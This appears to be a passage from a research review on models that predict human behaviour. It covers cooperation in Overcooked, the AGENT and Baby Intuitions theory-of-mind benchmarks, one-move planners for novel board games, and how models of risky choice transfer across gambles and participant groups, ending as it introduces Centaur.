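Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran an experiment close to the one Carroll and colleagues had proposed. Their agent trained only with itself, but in a vast number of randomly generated kitchens. On 100 new kitchens, it could cooperate with agents it had not trained with, while other agents trained on a single kitchen scored zero.

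Eighty people then played in two kitchens that were new to this agent but familiar to its main rivals. It scored higher than an agent that had practised with a varied population of partners, but lower than E3T, a method that makes the training partner's actions partly random and trains a network to predict them. Yet people rated the agent trained in many kitchens as the better partner, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it lost points by getting out of people's way and by adapting to them even when they played badly. So a machine's score can diverge from its usefulness to its partner, as reward and accuracy did in the merging study.

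In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied both the kitchens and the partners. They trained six partners by self-play across many kitchens and saved a copy of each at early, middle and late stages of learning, to represent different levels of skill. Another agent practised with all of them while learning to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move. When trained without this prediction task, it cooperated less well with unfamiliar agents.

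In tests with 73 human players, this agent had the highest average score of six methods, although it had never seen the test kitchens and four of the other methods had trained on them. It also predicted people's movements better than chance, despite having trained only with artificial partners. Its predictions were more accurate in games that went well, perhaps because skilled players are easier to predict.

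These studies show that a machine can cooperate with people without training on human data. They do not show that such methods beat a good human model, because in their human trials neither Jha and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included an agent trained with a cloned or planning-based model of people. Zhang and colleagues' agent also has an end-to-end model of its partners, which comes from simulated players. Those players learned by maximising the game's score, so the method still relies on people wanting roughly what the score rewards.

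*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how acting on a model's predictions can go wrong. In its version of Overcooked, soups can contain tomatoes, and a person who dislikes onions may want to cook only tomato soup. An agent trained with a population of score-maximising partners ignored the person's tomatoes and added onions to the pot, which produced worthless mixed soups. The paper proposes including simulated partners in training that have preferences of their own, even when those preferences lower the score.

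## Can the models handle kinds of situation that were absent from their training data?

Leaving a whole kind of situation out of the training data is a harder test than using unfamiliar kitchens in Overcooked, which still contained onions, pots and dishes and allowed the cooks the same moves. Some researchers have done this with animated characters, asking models to judge whether a character's behaviour fits what it did before. Others have given people board games with unfamiliar rules and tried to predict their judgements and moves.

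### Judging what a character will do next

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) uses a test format borrowed from experiments with infants. A model first receives one or more short 3D animations of a character, such as a cone or a cube, moving towards objects. It then receives a test video of the same character and rates how surprising the behaviour is. The test videos come in pairs, one consistent with the earlier animations and one not. A model is right about a pair if it rates the inconsistent video as more surprising, so guessing scores 0.5.

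The videos cover four scenarios:

| Scenario | What the first videos show | What happens in the surprising test video |
|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | The character always goes to one of two objects | It goes to the other object |
| Action efficiency | It takes a detour around or over an obstacle | It takes the same detour after the obstacle has gone |
| Unobserved constraints | It jumps or swerves behind a screen | The screen falls, and nothing behind it required the detour |
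| Cost-reward trade-offs | It overcomes a medium-sized obstacle to reach one object but not another | It chooses the second object when both are available |

Each scenario has two to five types of trial, meant to catch models that rely on shortcuts. For example, one type leaves a wall in the scene but out of the character's way, so a model that predicts a jump whenever there is a wall will be wrong. Shu and colleagues also asked 300 people to rate a quarter of the test videos. The average rating put every pair in the right order, and a single person's ratings did so for 91% of pairs.

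Their planning-based model is called BIPaCK, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge. It rebuilds each scene in a physics engine, a program that simulates how solid bodies move. It then tries out many guesses about the unknown quantities. Some of these are physical, such as friction, and others describe the character: how much reward each object brings and how costly it is to exert force. For each guess, a planner finds the path with the highest reward after subtracting the costs. The guess becomes more or less credible depending on how far this path is from the one the character took:

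P(observed path) = exp(−0.2 × distance between the two paths)

This has the form of the Boltzmann formula, with distance in place of cost and β fixed at 0.2. The training videos determine which guesses are plausible for characters in general, and the first videos in each trial adjust those guesses for one character. The surprise rating is the expected distance between the predicted path and the path in the test video.

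The end-to-end predictor, ToMnet-G, is a graph neural network, so it represents a scene as linked items (the character, the objects and the obstacles), each with a category, colour, position and size. It condenses the first videos of a character into a list of numbers, combines these with the start of the test scene, and predicts the character's path. Nothing in its design prevents that path from going through a wall. The network's surprise rating is the gap between the predicted path and the real one.

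| Training data | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| All types of trial | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| All but one type within a scenario | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| All but one scenario | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Even the network's score of 0.90 comes partly from a shortcut. In two of the four types of preference trial, the object the character likes less is also harder to reach. The network scored 1.0 on both by predicting that characters avoid difficult obstacles. In the other two types, both objects are equally hard to reach, so only the character's earlier choices show which one it prefers, and the network scored 0.57 and 0.67. BIPaCK scored at least 0.97 on all four.

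### A network that ignored walls

The network's lowest score was 0.05, on a held-out type of efficiency trial in which the surprising video shows a character passing through a wall. Guessing would have scored 0.5, so the network must have learned a rule that gave the wrong answer on almost all of these trials. In the types it trained on, the obstacle is removed, moved aside or made smaller in the test scene, or a door or bridge is added. The correct path is therefore always more direct than the character's earlier one. A network could do well on the training trials by expecting the most direct path, which in the wall trials goes through the wall. Shu and colleagues included the wall trials to detect models that follow this rule.

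The network's scores with other training data support this explanation. It scored 1.0 on the wall trials when its training included such trials, and 0.85 when it trained only on the other three scenarios, where characters often have to get past an obstacle. As in the merging study, the network could represent the right behaviour but lacked suitable examples, and here the most similar examples were also the most misleading.

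BIPaCK scored 1.0 on the wall trials when that type was held out of training. Its physics engine already treats walls as solid, so it did not have to learn this. It did worst on trials with a low wall, scoring between 0.75 and 0.85 in the three conditions. The character jumps over the wall, but BIPaCK sometimes predicted that it would go around, because training had given it inaccurate costs. BIPaCK adjusted these costs in the right direction after the first videos of each character, and without that adjustment its performance would have dropped by a further 10–15%.

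### How much the planner was given

In AGENT, a program written by the researchers randomly assigns each character a preferred object and moves the character through preset points, with a suitable jump or climb for each obstacle. BIPaCK assumes that characters want objects and take efficient routes to them, which is close to how the program works, though BIPaCK uses a different physics engine and has to infer the characters' preferences. No character has a habit that BIPaCK's planner can't represent, such as braking for a speed camera that is no longer there. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can apply broadly correct assumptions to new scenes. The human ratings show that people make similar assumptions when they watch the videos, which is weaker evidence about how people behave.

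Both models also received the true position and size of everything in the scene. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that BIPaCK needs an accurate 3D reconstruction and a model of the physics, which may not be available outside a simulation.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, gave networks far more training data, 28,000 episodes, but made the test less like the training. Simple shapes move around a flat grid seen from above. After eight example trials, a model must find one ending more surprising than another. The five tasks test whether it expects characters to

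- prefer particular objects
- have preferences that other characters may not share
- settle for another object when the preferred one is out of reach
- fetch a key only when a locked barrier is in the way
- take efficient paths, unless they have wandered before.

None of these tasks appears in the training data in the same form. In some training episodes, a character chooses between two objects beside it. In others, it crosses the grid to reach a single object. The preference test combines the two by having the character choose between two distant objects. The surprising ending also looks more like the examples than the unsurprising one does, because the character takes its usual path to the usual place. But the objects have swapped positions, so it arrives at the one it had always avoided.

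Gandhi and colleagues tested two behaviour-cloning networks and one that predicts the next video frame. All three learned the training tasks but failed the preference test. Two scored about 48%, slightly below chance, and tended to predict that the character would go to the closer object. The other scored 26% because it had learned that characters return to the same place. The networks were very good at predicting efficient paths, but two of them predicted efficient paths even for characters that had wandered in every example.

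*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presents a planning-based model for the same tasks. The model assumes that characters are Boltzmann-rational but estimates β separately for each one. A character that wanders gets a low β, so further wandering causes little surprise. The model also estimates how likely each character is to choose each object. If its prior is equivalent to one visit to a blue object and one to a red object, then after eight actual visits to the blue one, the probability of a ninth is (1 + 8) / (2 + 8), or 90%. For a new character, the probability returns to 50%. If walls surround the blue object, the model rules it out and predicts a visit to the red one.

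This model gives each test video three plausibility scores between 0 and 1. The first is low if the video changes the model's estimate of the character's goal, the second if it changes the estimate of the character's efficiency, and the third if it contains a movement that the model can't explain well. The model multiplies the scores, so one very low score is enough to make a video implausible.

### Later networks on the same tests

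Later networks improved on the first three, though none did well on every task. In 2022, Hein and Diepold tested a video transformer, which compares frames across a whole video. *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) introduced IRENE, which combines a graph network with a transformer. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model put in the right order.

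| Task | Best of the first three networks | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Different characters | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient action | 88.8 | 77.1 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| Keys and barriers | 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |

The last column is not strictly comparable with the others. The networks' surprise is their largest prediction error during the test video, whereas Tan and colleagues tuned their model's plausibility scores on synthetic data that Bortoletto and colleagues describe as similar to the test set. Bortoletto and colleagues left the model out of their comparison because of this tuning and the model's strong assumptions. Tan and colleagues also wrote the rules of the grid into their model, including how keys work, and gave it the positions of everything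 on the grid. Having those positions can't explain its lead over IRENE, which also received the objects' positions, along with their shapes and colours, from a data file.

IRENE's scores depended heavily on details of its design. When Bortoletto and colleagues gave it only the spatial relations between adjacent items, it scored 98% on the task with different characters. But it scored only 32% on one of the tests of efficient paths, because it no longer had information about more distant obstacles.

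More relevant training data didn't always help either. Leaving out the training episodes with keys and barriers raised IRENE's score on the corresponding task from 71.5% to 80.4%. Without those episodes, IRENE tended to ignore barriers. This is correct in two of the task's three parts, where there is either no barrier or one that blocks nothing important, so a model can score higher on average despite having learned less about how the world works.

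Infants who watched some of the benchmark's videos did not always respond as its designers expected, so a model could score perfectly and still fail to predict infants' reactions. On the task with different characters, the infants' responses differed from those of all the models.

AGENT has attracted less follow-up work. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on it but could not reproduce the original models because the code had not been published, and they reported that no other paper had used the benchmark by then. Some later work on inferring goals uses language models instead. *AutoToM* (2025), for example, prompts a language model to propose the goals a character might have.

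### People who have never played the game

The animated characters' behavior is programmed, so these benchmarks can't show how a planner handles real human choices. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied more than 1,000 people and 121 two-player board games, nearly all new to the participants. The games are variations on tic-tac-toe that differ in board size, the number of pieces needed in a row, and whether diagonals count. In some, one player gets an extra piece or a handicap, and in others the first player to complete a row loses.

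Their planning-based model, the Intuitive Gamer, looks only one move ahead. It scores each possible move by adding three terms:

value = 2^(length of own line) + 2^(length of the opponent's line blocked − 0.5) + 2^(closeness to the centre)

Subtracting 0.5 makes blocking a line worth slightly less than building one of the same length. The model adds a bonus for a winning move and doesn't subtract 0.5 for a move that stops the opponent from winning. It then uses the Boltzmann formula to pick a move. Suppose four in a row wins. One move gives the player a line of three and blocks nothing, while another stops the opponent from making a line of three and builds nothing. If both are equally close to the centre, their values differ by about 2, so the model is nearly eight times as likely to choose the first.

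Collins and colleagues did not train this model on human moves. They gave the three terms equal weight and chose the powers of two before collecting any data on how people played. The model evaluates a game as a whole by playing it against itself six times and averaging the results. They chose six because it best reproduced how much people's answers varied.

In the first experiment, 238 people read the rules of several games and estimated the chance of a draw and the chance that the first player would win if there was no draw. These two estimates give the first player's expected payoff, on a scale from −1 to 1. If someone expects a draw 20% of the time and a first-player win in 70% of the other games, the expected payoff is 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.32.

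The table compares four models by R², the share of the variation between games that a model's predictions account for. The noise ceiling for people's judgements is 0.82.

| Model | Board positions evaluated per move | R² with people's judgements | R² with payoffs under optimal play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | none | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Intuitive Gamer | 57 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Expert Gamer | 31,418 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
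| Monte Carlo tree search | 523,297 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The Expert Gamer looks about five moves ahead and evaluates the whole board. Monte Carlo tree search judges a move by playing many random games from the resulting position to the end. In the 78 games for which Collins and colleagues could estimate the outcome of optimal play, both models predict that outcome much better than the Intuitive Gamer does, but they are worse at predicting people. People's own judgements had an R² of 0.62 with the optimal payoffs.

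Despite the Intuitive Gamer's near-perfect score, its predictions about draws were much more extreme than people's and fell well short of the noise ceiling. They improved when the model stopped some of its simulated games early and counted them as draws. The experiment may also have encouraged people to use a method like the model's, because they had to spend at least a minute on each game and could try out moves on a practice board.

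A separate group of 246 people rated how much fun the games would be. Collins and colleagues used the Intuitive Gamer's simulated games to estimate how balanced each game was, how long it lasted and how much it rewarded thinking. A regression on these features predicted the fun ratings with an R² of 0.57, close to the ceiling of 0.60.

### Predicting people's moves

In another experiment, 302 people played against each other in 40 of the games and in tic-tac-toe, one match per game. On geometric average over 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer gave the move a person chose about 1.7 times as much probability as the Expert Gamer did, and twice as much as random play did. Collins and colleagues also modelled the moves in each game as a mixture of the three, and the Intuitive Gamer was the largest component in 37 of the 41 games. When they did the same for each player, it was the largest component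 for 259 of the 302, though some people played more like the Expert Gamer or more randomly.

The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which most people already knew, and some games in which completing a row loses. The Intuitive Gamer's advantage also shrank late in a match, when deeper planners did about as well. People may find it easier to think ahead, or be more willing to, when there are fewer empty squares.

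Another group of people watched recordings of these matches and marked where the next piece should go. The model's probabilities were close to the group's for most positions. The model also gave the actual next move about as much probability as the observers did, so in this kind of game it predicted a stranger's move roughly as well as other people could.

### Planning about as much as people do

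These results show that planners don't always predict people well when conditions change. All three non-random models use the rules of every game and the correct goal, so none has to learn anything when the rules change. Yet two predict people much less accurately than the third. A planner's predictions stay accurate on a new task only if it plans about as much as the people it is modelling.

The Expert Gamer also evaluates the board differently from the Intuitive Gamer, so its lower score can't be attributed to search depth alone. Collins and colleagues therefore tested a version of the Intuitive Gamer that looks three moves ahead. This version also predicted people's payoff judgements less well than the one-move version. When they removed the randomness from the Intuitive Gamer's choices, so that it always chose the highest-valued move, its R² fell to 0.53.

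A planner that predicts beginners well may become less accurate as they gain experience, even if the rules stay the same. The Expert Gamer is based on a model of people who had practised a version of four-in-a-row for hours, and those people looked several moves ahead. Such a change in how people play is a response shift, and the planner would need a new search depth as well as new weights.

The Intuitive Gamer's scoring terms also come from the researchers' knowledge of games where players make lines. Collins and colleagues leave open how such terms could extend to chess, Go or cooperative games. The model can handle a new board size or winning condition without any data, but someone would first have to work out what beginners pay attention to in a different family of games.

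### Language models and new games

A language model can read the rules of a new game, so nobody has to write a scoring formula for it. Collins and colleagues gave several language models a version of the participants' instructions and sampled 20 answers per game from each. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came closest both to people's payoff judgements and to the optimal payoffs. Most of the language models predicted ratings of fun less well than the features from the Intuitive Gamer's simulations did, though o1 was a partial exception.

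It is hard to tell how a reasoning model reaches these judgements. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found that the amount of reasoning text a model produced was not closely related to people's judgements or to its own. The text sometimes compared a new game with a familiar one such as Connect 4, or discussed the advantage of moving first. It also contained implausible claims, such as wrong estimates of how often the first player would win.

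Language models far stronger than o1 are now available, but they may not predict beginners better. The deeper planners played better than the Intuitive Gamer but predicted people less accurately. A language model might avoid this problem if it can estimate both the best move and what a beginner would overlook.

### Whether the networks had a fair chance

ToMnet-G had to learn about solid objects, effort and preferences from only 1,920 training trials, whereas BIPaCK's designers had supplied most of this knowledge in advance. Shu and colleagues write that training from scratch on their data alone "will not work", and suggest building in more structure or training on other data first. Gandhi and colleagues also allow models to learn from other sources before taking their test. Infants need only a few examples in the laboratory, but they already have months of experience with people and objects.

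The comparison still helps someone with a small data set choose between the two kinds of model. It is much weaker evidence of what a network could do after broad pretraining. IRENE and the video transformer show that better designs can remove some of the failures, although neither had the kind of experience that an infant has before the task.

The board games give even less evidence about end-to-end predictors. Collins and colleagues compared their model with other planners, with language models and with a simple regression on yes-or-no traits of each game, such as whether the board is square. They fitted the regression to people's payoff judgements for 70% of the games, and it reached an R² of only 0.33 on the rest. But the regression adds up the effect of each trait separately, so it can't represent how one rule changes the importance of another, and a flexible network might do better.

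A fairer test would be to train a network on people's moves in some of these games and measure how well it predicts their moves in the others. The 9,892 recorded moves may be too few, but the network could first learn from simulated play in many randomly generated games, much as Zhang and colleagues' Overcooked agent learned from simulated partners in many kitchens. To predict beginners' moves, it would probably also need examples of unskilled play.

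## How well do models of risky choice carry over to new gambles and new people?

Training a flexible network on some tasks and testing it on others is easier with gambles than with board games. A few numbers describe each gamble and a choice takes seconds, so researchers have recorded people's choices on thousands of gambles and repeated the same questions in dozens of countries. The structured models in this field are one-step theories that do not involve planning.

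### Putting a value on a gamble

A lottery that pays $100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has an average payout of $10. A person's certainty equivalent for this lottery is the guaranteed payment they would find exactly as good as playing it. That amount may be more or less than $10.

If *v* is the subjective value of a prize, expected utility theory values a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise as follows:

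value = p × v(z₁) + (1 − p) × v(z₂)

A common form for gains is v(z) = z^(1 − η), where η (eta) lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for people who dislike risk more. If η is 0.2, the $100 prize has a value of 100^0.8, or 39.8, and the lottery has a tenth of that value. The predicted certainty equivalent is $5.62, the guaranteed amount with the same value as the lottery.

Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version of prospect theory, also replaces each probability with a decision weight *w*:

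value = w(p) × v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) × v(z₂)

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here v(z) is z^α for gains and −(−z)^β for losses, so the two can curve differently. When γ (gamma) is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little, while δ (delta) raises or lowers all the weights. If γ is 0.5 and δ is 1, a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.25. With α at 0.8, the certainty equivalent rises to $17.68, more than the lottery pays on average. If the chance of winning is 0.9 instead, the weight is only 0.75 and the certainty equivalent is $69.80, well below the average payout of $90. Expected utility with this form of *v* can explain why someone would value the second lottery below its average payout, but not why they would value the first above its average.

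The theory is called "cumulative" because, when a lottery has more than two prizes, it ranks them and applies *w* to the chance of winning at least a certain amount. This prevents it from valuing a stochastically dominated gamble above its rival. A dominated gamble is never more likely than the other to reach any given amount, and is less likely to reach at least one. Modellers can predict a choice between two gambles by putting their values into the Boltzmann formula.

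### Competitions with a few hundred gambles

Early attempts to replace these theories with machine learning had little data. Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016), in *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning*, describe a 2015 competition for models that could reproduce 14 classic choice biases and predict people's repeated choices between two gambles. The organisers supplied their own theory, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which was a very good predictor.

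BEAST simulates thousands of people. Each one estimates the difference between the gambles' average payouts, then imagines a few outcomes of each gamble and adds the difference between those outcomes. The simulated person imagines some outcomes in a biased way, for example by treating all prizes as equally likely or by assuming the worst outcome will occur. The model then adds random noise, and the sign of the total determines which gamble the person chooses.

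Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, report on a second competition, held in 2018. Entrants were given people's choices on 210 problems and had to predict choices on 60 more, which the organisers published only after the deadline. Only one of the 20 submitted models used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th. The winner combined machine learning with BEAST. A purely behavioural model that borrowed heavily from BEAST came second and was not significantly worse.

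The organisers measured each model's accuracy as an equivalent number of observations, which is how many people a researcher would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner scored 23.7, the behavioural runner-up 22.7 and the theory-free model 15.2.

Which theory a model used mattered as much as whether it used one. For gambles with known probabilities, before participants had seen any results, BEAST scored 15.2, compared with 7.2 for the better of two versions of cumulative prospect theory. BEAST did better even though its main assumptions are about what people do after feedback.

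All 270 problems came from the same space of possible gambles, so this was a weak test of distribution shift. The theory-free model probably lost because 210 problems were too few to learn from.

### A network with nearly 10,000 gambles

A much larger data set changed the ranking. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) presented more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 choice problems in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) analysed 9,831 of these problems in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, training models on about 9,000 and testing them on the rest. The participants were online workers whose bonus depended on one of their choices.

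Peterson and colleagues built a series of networks with fewer and fewer restrictions, so that each step showed how much a particular assumption worsened predictions. The most restricted network kept the expected utility formula and learned only the shape of *v*. The next also learned *w*. The third could combine a gamble's prizes and probabilities in any way, as long as it valued each gamble separately. The last took in both gambles at once and had no restrictions.

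| Model | Problems on which it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned *v* | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, with a learned *v* and *w* | 82.3% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |

The largest improvement came from the last step, which let the network compare the gambles directly. How much people value a gamble therefore seems to depend on the alternative. A $20 prize might look generous beside a gamble that pays at most $5 but poor beside one that could pay $100. When Peterson and colleagues looked for the source of the effect, they found that letting the value of a prize depend on the prizes in both gambles helped a lot, while letting it depend only on the other prizes in the same gamble helped slightly.

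They used this finding to build the mixture of theories in the last row. It has two versions of *v*, one with a strong aversion to losses, and two versions of *w*, one of which exaggerates small probabilities. Small networks take both gambles as input and determine the blend of versions. For dominated gambles, the model instead predicts one fixed rate of mistakes. It matched the unrestricted network and needed less data.

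With only as much data as earlier experiments had provided, the theories still predicted better than the networks. BEAST predicted best at that scale, and the unrestricted network overtook it only as the training set grew. The learned version of prospect theory needed about a fifth of the data to outperform every previously proposed form of *w*. Peterson and colleagues suggest that theories of choice may have stayed simple because there was too little data to support more complicated ones.

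The 84.8% applies to new gambles of the same kind as those in the training data, played by people recruited in the same way. The main findings also held for another 1,000 problems with new participants, but they were also recruited from an online platform.

### Online workers and laboratory students

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested how well models carry over to new participants. They trained models on the online data and tested them on the 2015 competition's data, which came from students in university laboratories, and then did the reverse. Few gambles appear in both data sets, but all come from the same problem space, so the data sets differ mainly in who was choosing and under what conditions.

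The table gives mean squared errors multiplied by 100. On this scale, an error of 1 means that a model's prediction of the share of people choosing a gamble is typically off by ten percentage points.

| Model | Trained on | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Network | Simulated choices, then laboratory | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Network | Simulated choices, then online | 1.38 | 1.00 |
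| Network | Online only | 1.94 | 1.30 |

These figures are best compared down each column, because the online averages are noisier and so harder for any model to match. Only about 20 people answered each online problem, compared with at least 125 for each laboratory problem.

Both kinds of network were much less accurate on the other group's choices. The network for online choices was trained on nearly a hundred times as many gambles as the one for laboratory choices, yet its error on laboratory choices was 2.6 times as large. Training on more gambles from one group does not help predict another group that responds differently. BEAST's structure came from theory, but its error on online choices was almost as large as that of the network trained on laboratory choices.

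To find the cause, Thomas and colleagues compared the laboratory and online networks' predictions on the same gambles. In a linear model, the basic numbers that define a gamble explained only 12% of the variation in the networks' disagreement. Adding measures such as the difference between the two gambles' average payouts raised this to 49%. The networks disagreed most when one gamble was clearly better, and in those cases the online network's predictions were always closer to an even split.

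Dominated gambles show this. In an example from the paper, gamble A pays $96 with probability 0.90, $14 with probability 0.05 and $12 with probability 0.05. Gamble B pays $96 with probability 0.85, $90 with probability 0.05 and $12 with probability 0.10. B is dominated because A is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, so nobody who wants more money should choose B. For nearly all gambles of this type, 84% to 100% of students chose the better option. Among the online workers, the range was 62% to 97%.

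Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers were simply choosing less carefully. They added two kinds of noise to the laboratory network's predictions. In the adjusted model, some workers guess and the rest have weaker preferences, which it represents by multiplying the log-odds of each choice by a number below 1. The best fit had 27.6% of workers guessing and a multiplier of 0.62. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% will choose a gamble, the weaker preferences reduce this to 86%, and the guessing reduces it further to 76%.

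With these two numbers, the laboratory network's error on online choices fell from 2.77 to 1.53, closing more than half of its gap with the networks trained online. The correction made its predictions of laboratory choices worse, as expected if the students' choices were less noisy than the online participants'.

So the online networks partly learned how carelessly a particular group of people chose. The same is true of the mixture of theories, because its fixed rate of mistakes on dominated gambles came from the online data. But the context effects that Peterson and colleagues found could still be real, because this kind of noise pulls all choices towards an even split and doesn't explain why a gamble's value would depend on the alternative.

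The noise account also has limits. The data contain only average choice rates, so they cannot directly show that 27.6% of workers guessed. The conditions also differed in other ways. Students made 25 choices per problem and earned about 45 shekels on average, while workers made ten and received $0.75 plus a bonus. Thomas and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether online workers pay less attention than laboratory participants.

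### Forty-four groups of participants

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* covers 44 groups of participants, so it gives a better idea of how often a theory or a flexible model will fail, which a comparison of two data sets cannot show. Andrews and colleagues used expected utility, cumulative prospect theory and two flexible methods, a random forest and kernel regression, to predict these groups' certainty equivalents for lotteries with two possible prizes.

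A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize exceeds $20, and predicts people's average answer for each group. Kernel regression bases its prediction mostly on people's answers to similar lotteries.

When training and test data came from the same group, each flexible method had a lower error than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was only 1.06 times the forest's, while expected utility's was 1.21 times the forest's.

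The results changed when the models had to predict a different group from the one they trained on. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile across all pairs of groups:

| Model | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
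| Kernel regression | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The 2023 version of the paper presents these as 81% forecast intervals for a new group, although the sharper calculation described earlier gives 86%. The lower ends of the intervals are almost identical across models, so all of the models transfer well between some pairs of groups. They differ in how badly they can fail: at the upper end, the forest's error is more than six times the lowest achievable error, while prospect theory's is less than three times.

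Expected utility was the least accurate of the four models within a group, but the top of its range is the lowest. It has only one number to estimate, and an unusual group of participants can't distort it very far.

The forest predicted better than prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, but rarely by much. When it did worse, its error was sometimes much larger than the theory's, and in the most extreme pair it was almost 33 times as large. Anyone who has to avoid large errors therefore has a strong reason to prefer prospect theory, though people who care about typical accuracy might see little reason to.

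### Why the lotteries matter more than the people

Differences in how groups of people value lotteries do not explain why the flexible methods failed. In the 30-country study mentioned earlier, 29 of the 30 groups answered questions about the same 27 lotteries, and the other group answered questions about 23 of them. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with only these 30 groups, the theories and the flexible methods had indistinguishable ranges of transfer error.

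An example adapted from theirs shows why. Suppose people in one group say a 50% chance of $10 is worth $3 to them. Expected utility fits this answer exactly if η is 0.42. A decision tree trained only on this lottery predicts $3 for every lottery.

If a second group values the same lottery at $4, both models predict $3, which is a dollar too low. This is response shift, and the theory has no advantage because nothing in its structure indicates that the new group likes risk more. Suppose a third group is offered a different lottery, which pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, and values it at $11. The theory predicts $10.87, but the tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery can't pay less than $10. This is mostly covariate shift, and the theory does better because its formula connects the new lottery to the old one.

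Further analysis supports this explanation. Andrews and colleagues tried to predict the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's using only descriptions of the lotteries, not anyone's answers. Their predictions had 70% less squared error than always guessing the average. The most informative single feature was whether the larger prize varied at all in the training data. Models trained on the three groups where it never varied produced many of the worst failures. The forest's error averaged 5.5 times prospect theory's when training used these groups, compared with 1.4 times for all other pairs.

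This also explains why the theories' lead shrank with three training groups, which are less likely to leave out a whole kind of lottery. The main change was that the forest's range narrowed considerably.

Flexibility alone can't explain the results. Liang's restrictiveness score showed that prospect theory can fit a wide range of rules for two-prize lotteries, so it is not much more rigid than a random forest for these lotteries. The two models differ in their predictions for lotteries that were not in the training data.

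The choice of flexible methods also favoured the theories. A random forest averages answers from its training data, so it can never predict a certainty equivalent above the highest one in that data. The prediction from this form of kernel regression shrinks towards zero as a lottery becomes less like those in the training data. Neither method is a large neural network, and no group answered questions about more than 66 lotteries. If a network were trained on thousands of varied gambles, fewer of the test lotteries would be unlike its training data. It would still have trouble, as BEAST did, with a group like the laboratory students, who responded differently to familiar gambles.

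### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* by Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) is the final report on the 2018 competition. On two large data sets, the winning hybrid model predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. In experimental settings absent from its training data, it also predicted better than direct extrapolation from behaviour observed elsewhere. Theory can therefore improve predictions even when data are plentiful, at least as an input to a learned model.

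It is less clear whether the structure in people's choices is the same across experiments. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, measured how well a few simple rules with no adjustable numbers could account for each person's choices. For example, one rule picks the gamble whose most likely payoff is higher, and another focuses on the payoffs that contrast most. Two further rules, always choosing the left option and always choosing the right, ensure that some rule fits every choice. These two rules alone produce a score of about 0.52, so only the excess above that level is evidence of real structure.

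The average excess was 0.028 in the 2018 competition data, 0.015 in a separate experiment with more complicated lotteries, and 0.006 in the 2015 data, where Seror describes it as barely detectable. Within the 2018 data, though, the pattern held for new people. The best three rules, which Seror selected using half of the participants, recovered 82% of the excess in the other half.

Seror's index measures how compactly rules can describe choices already made, so it is only indirect evidence about prediction. But the difference between the two competitions suggests that a short list of rules found in one experiment may not apply in the next. Even BEAST, which the competition organisers designed for gambles like these, could not reproduce the regularity in the choices of 53% of the 2018 participants.

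## Do language models trained on human choices hold up on new experiments?

BEAST and prospect theory can predict only choices between gambles. A language model can read the instructions for any experiment described in words, so researchers can train one model on many kinds of task and test it on another kind. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) did this with an end-to-end predictor called Centaur.

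### Training on 160 experiments

Centaur was trained on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. The experiments include gambles, memory tests, games in which people learn which option pays best, and tasks that require planning several steps ahead. Binz and colleagues rewrote each experiment as text. Each training example is one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw, every choice and any feedback.

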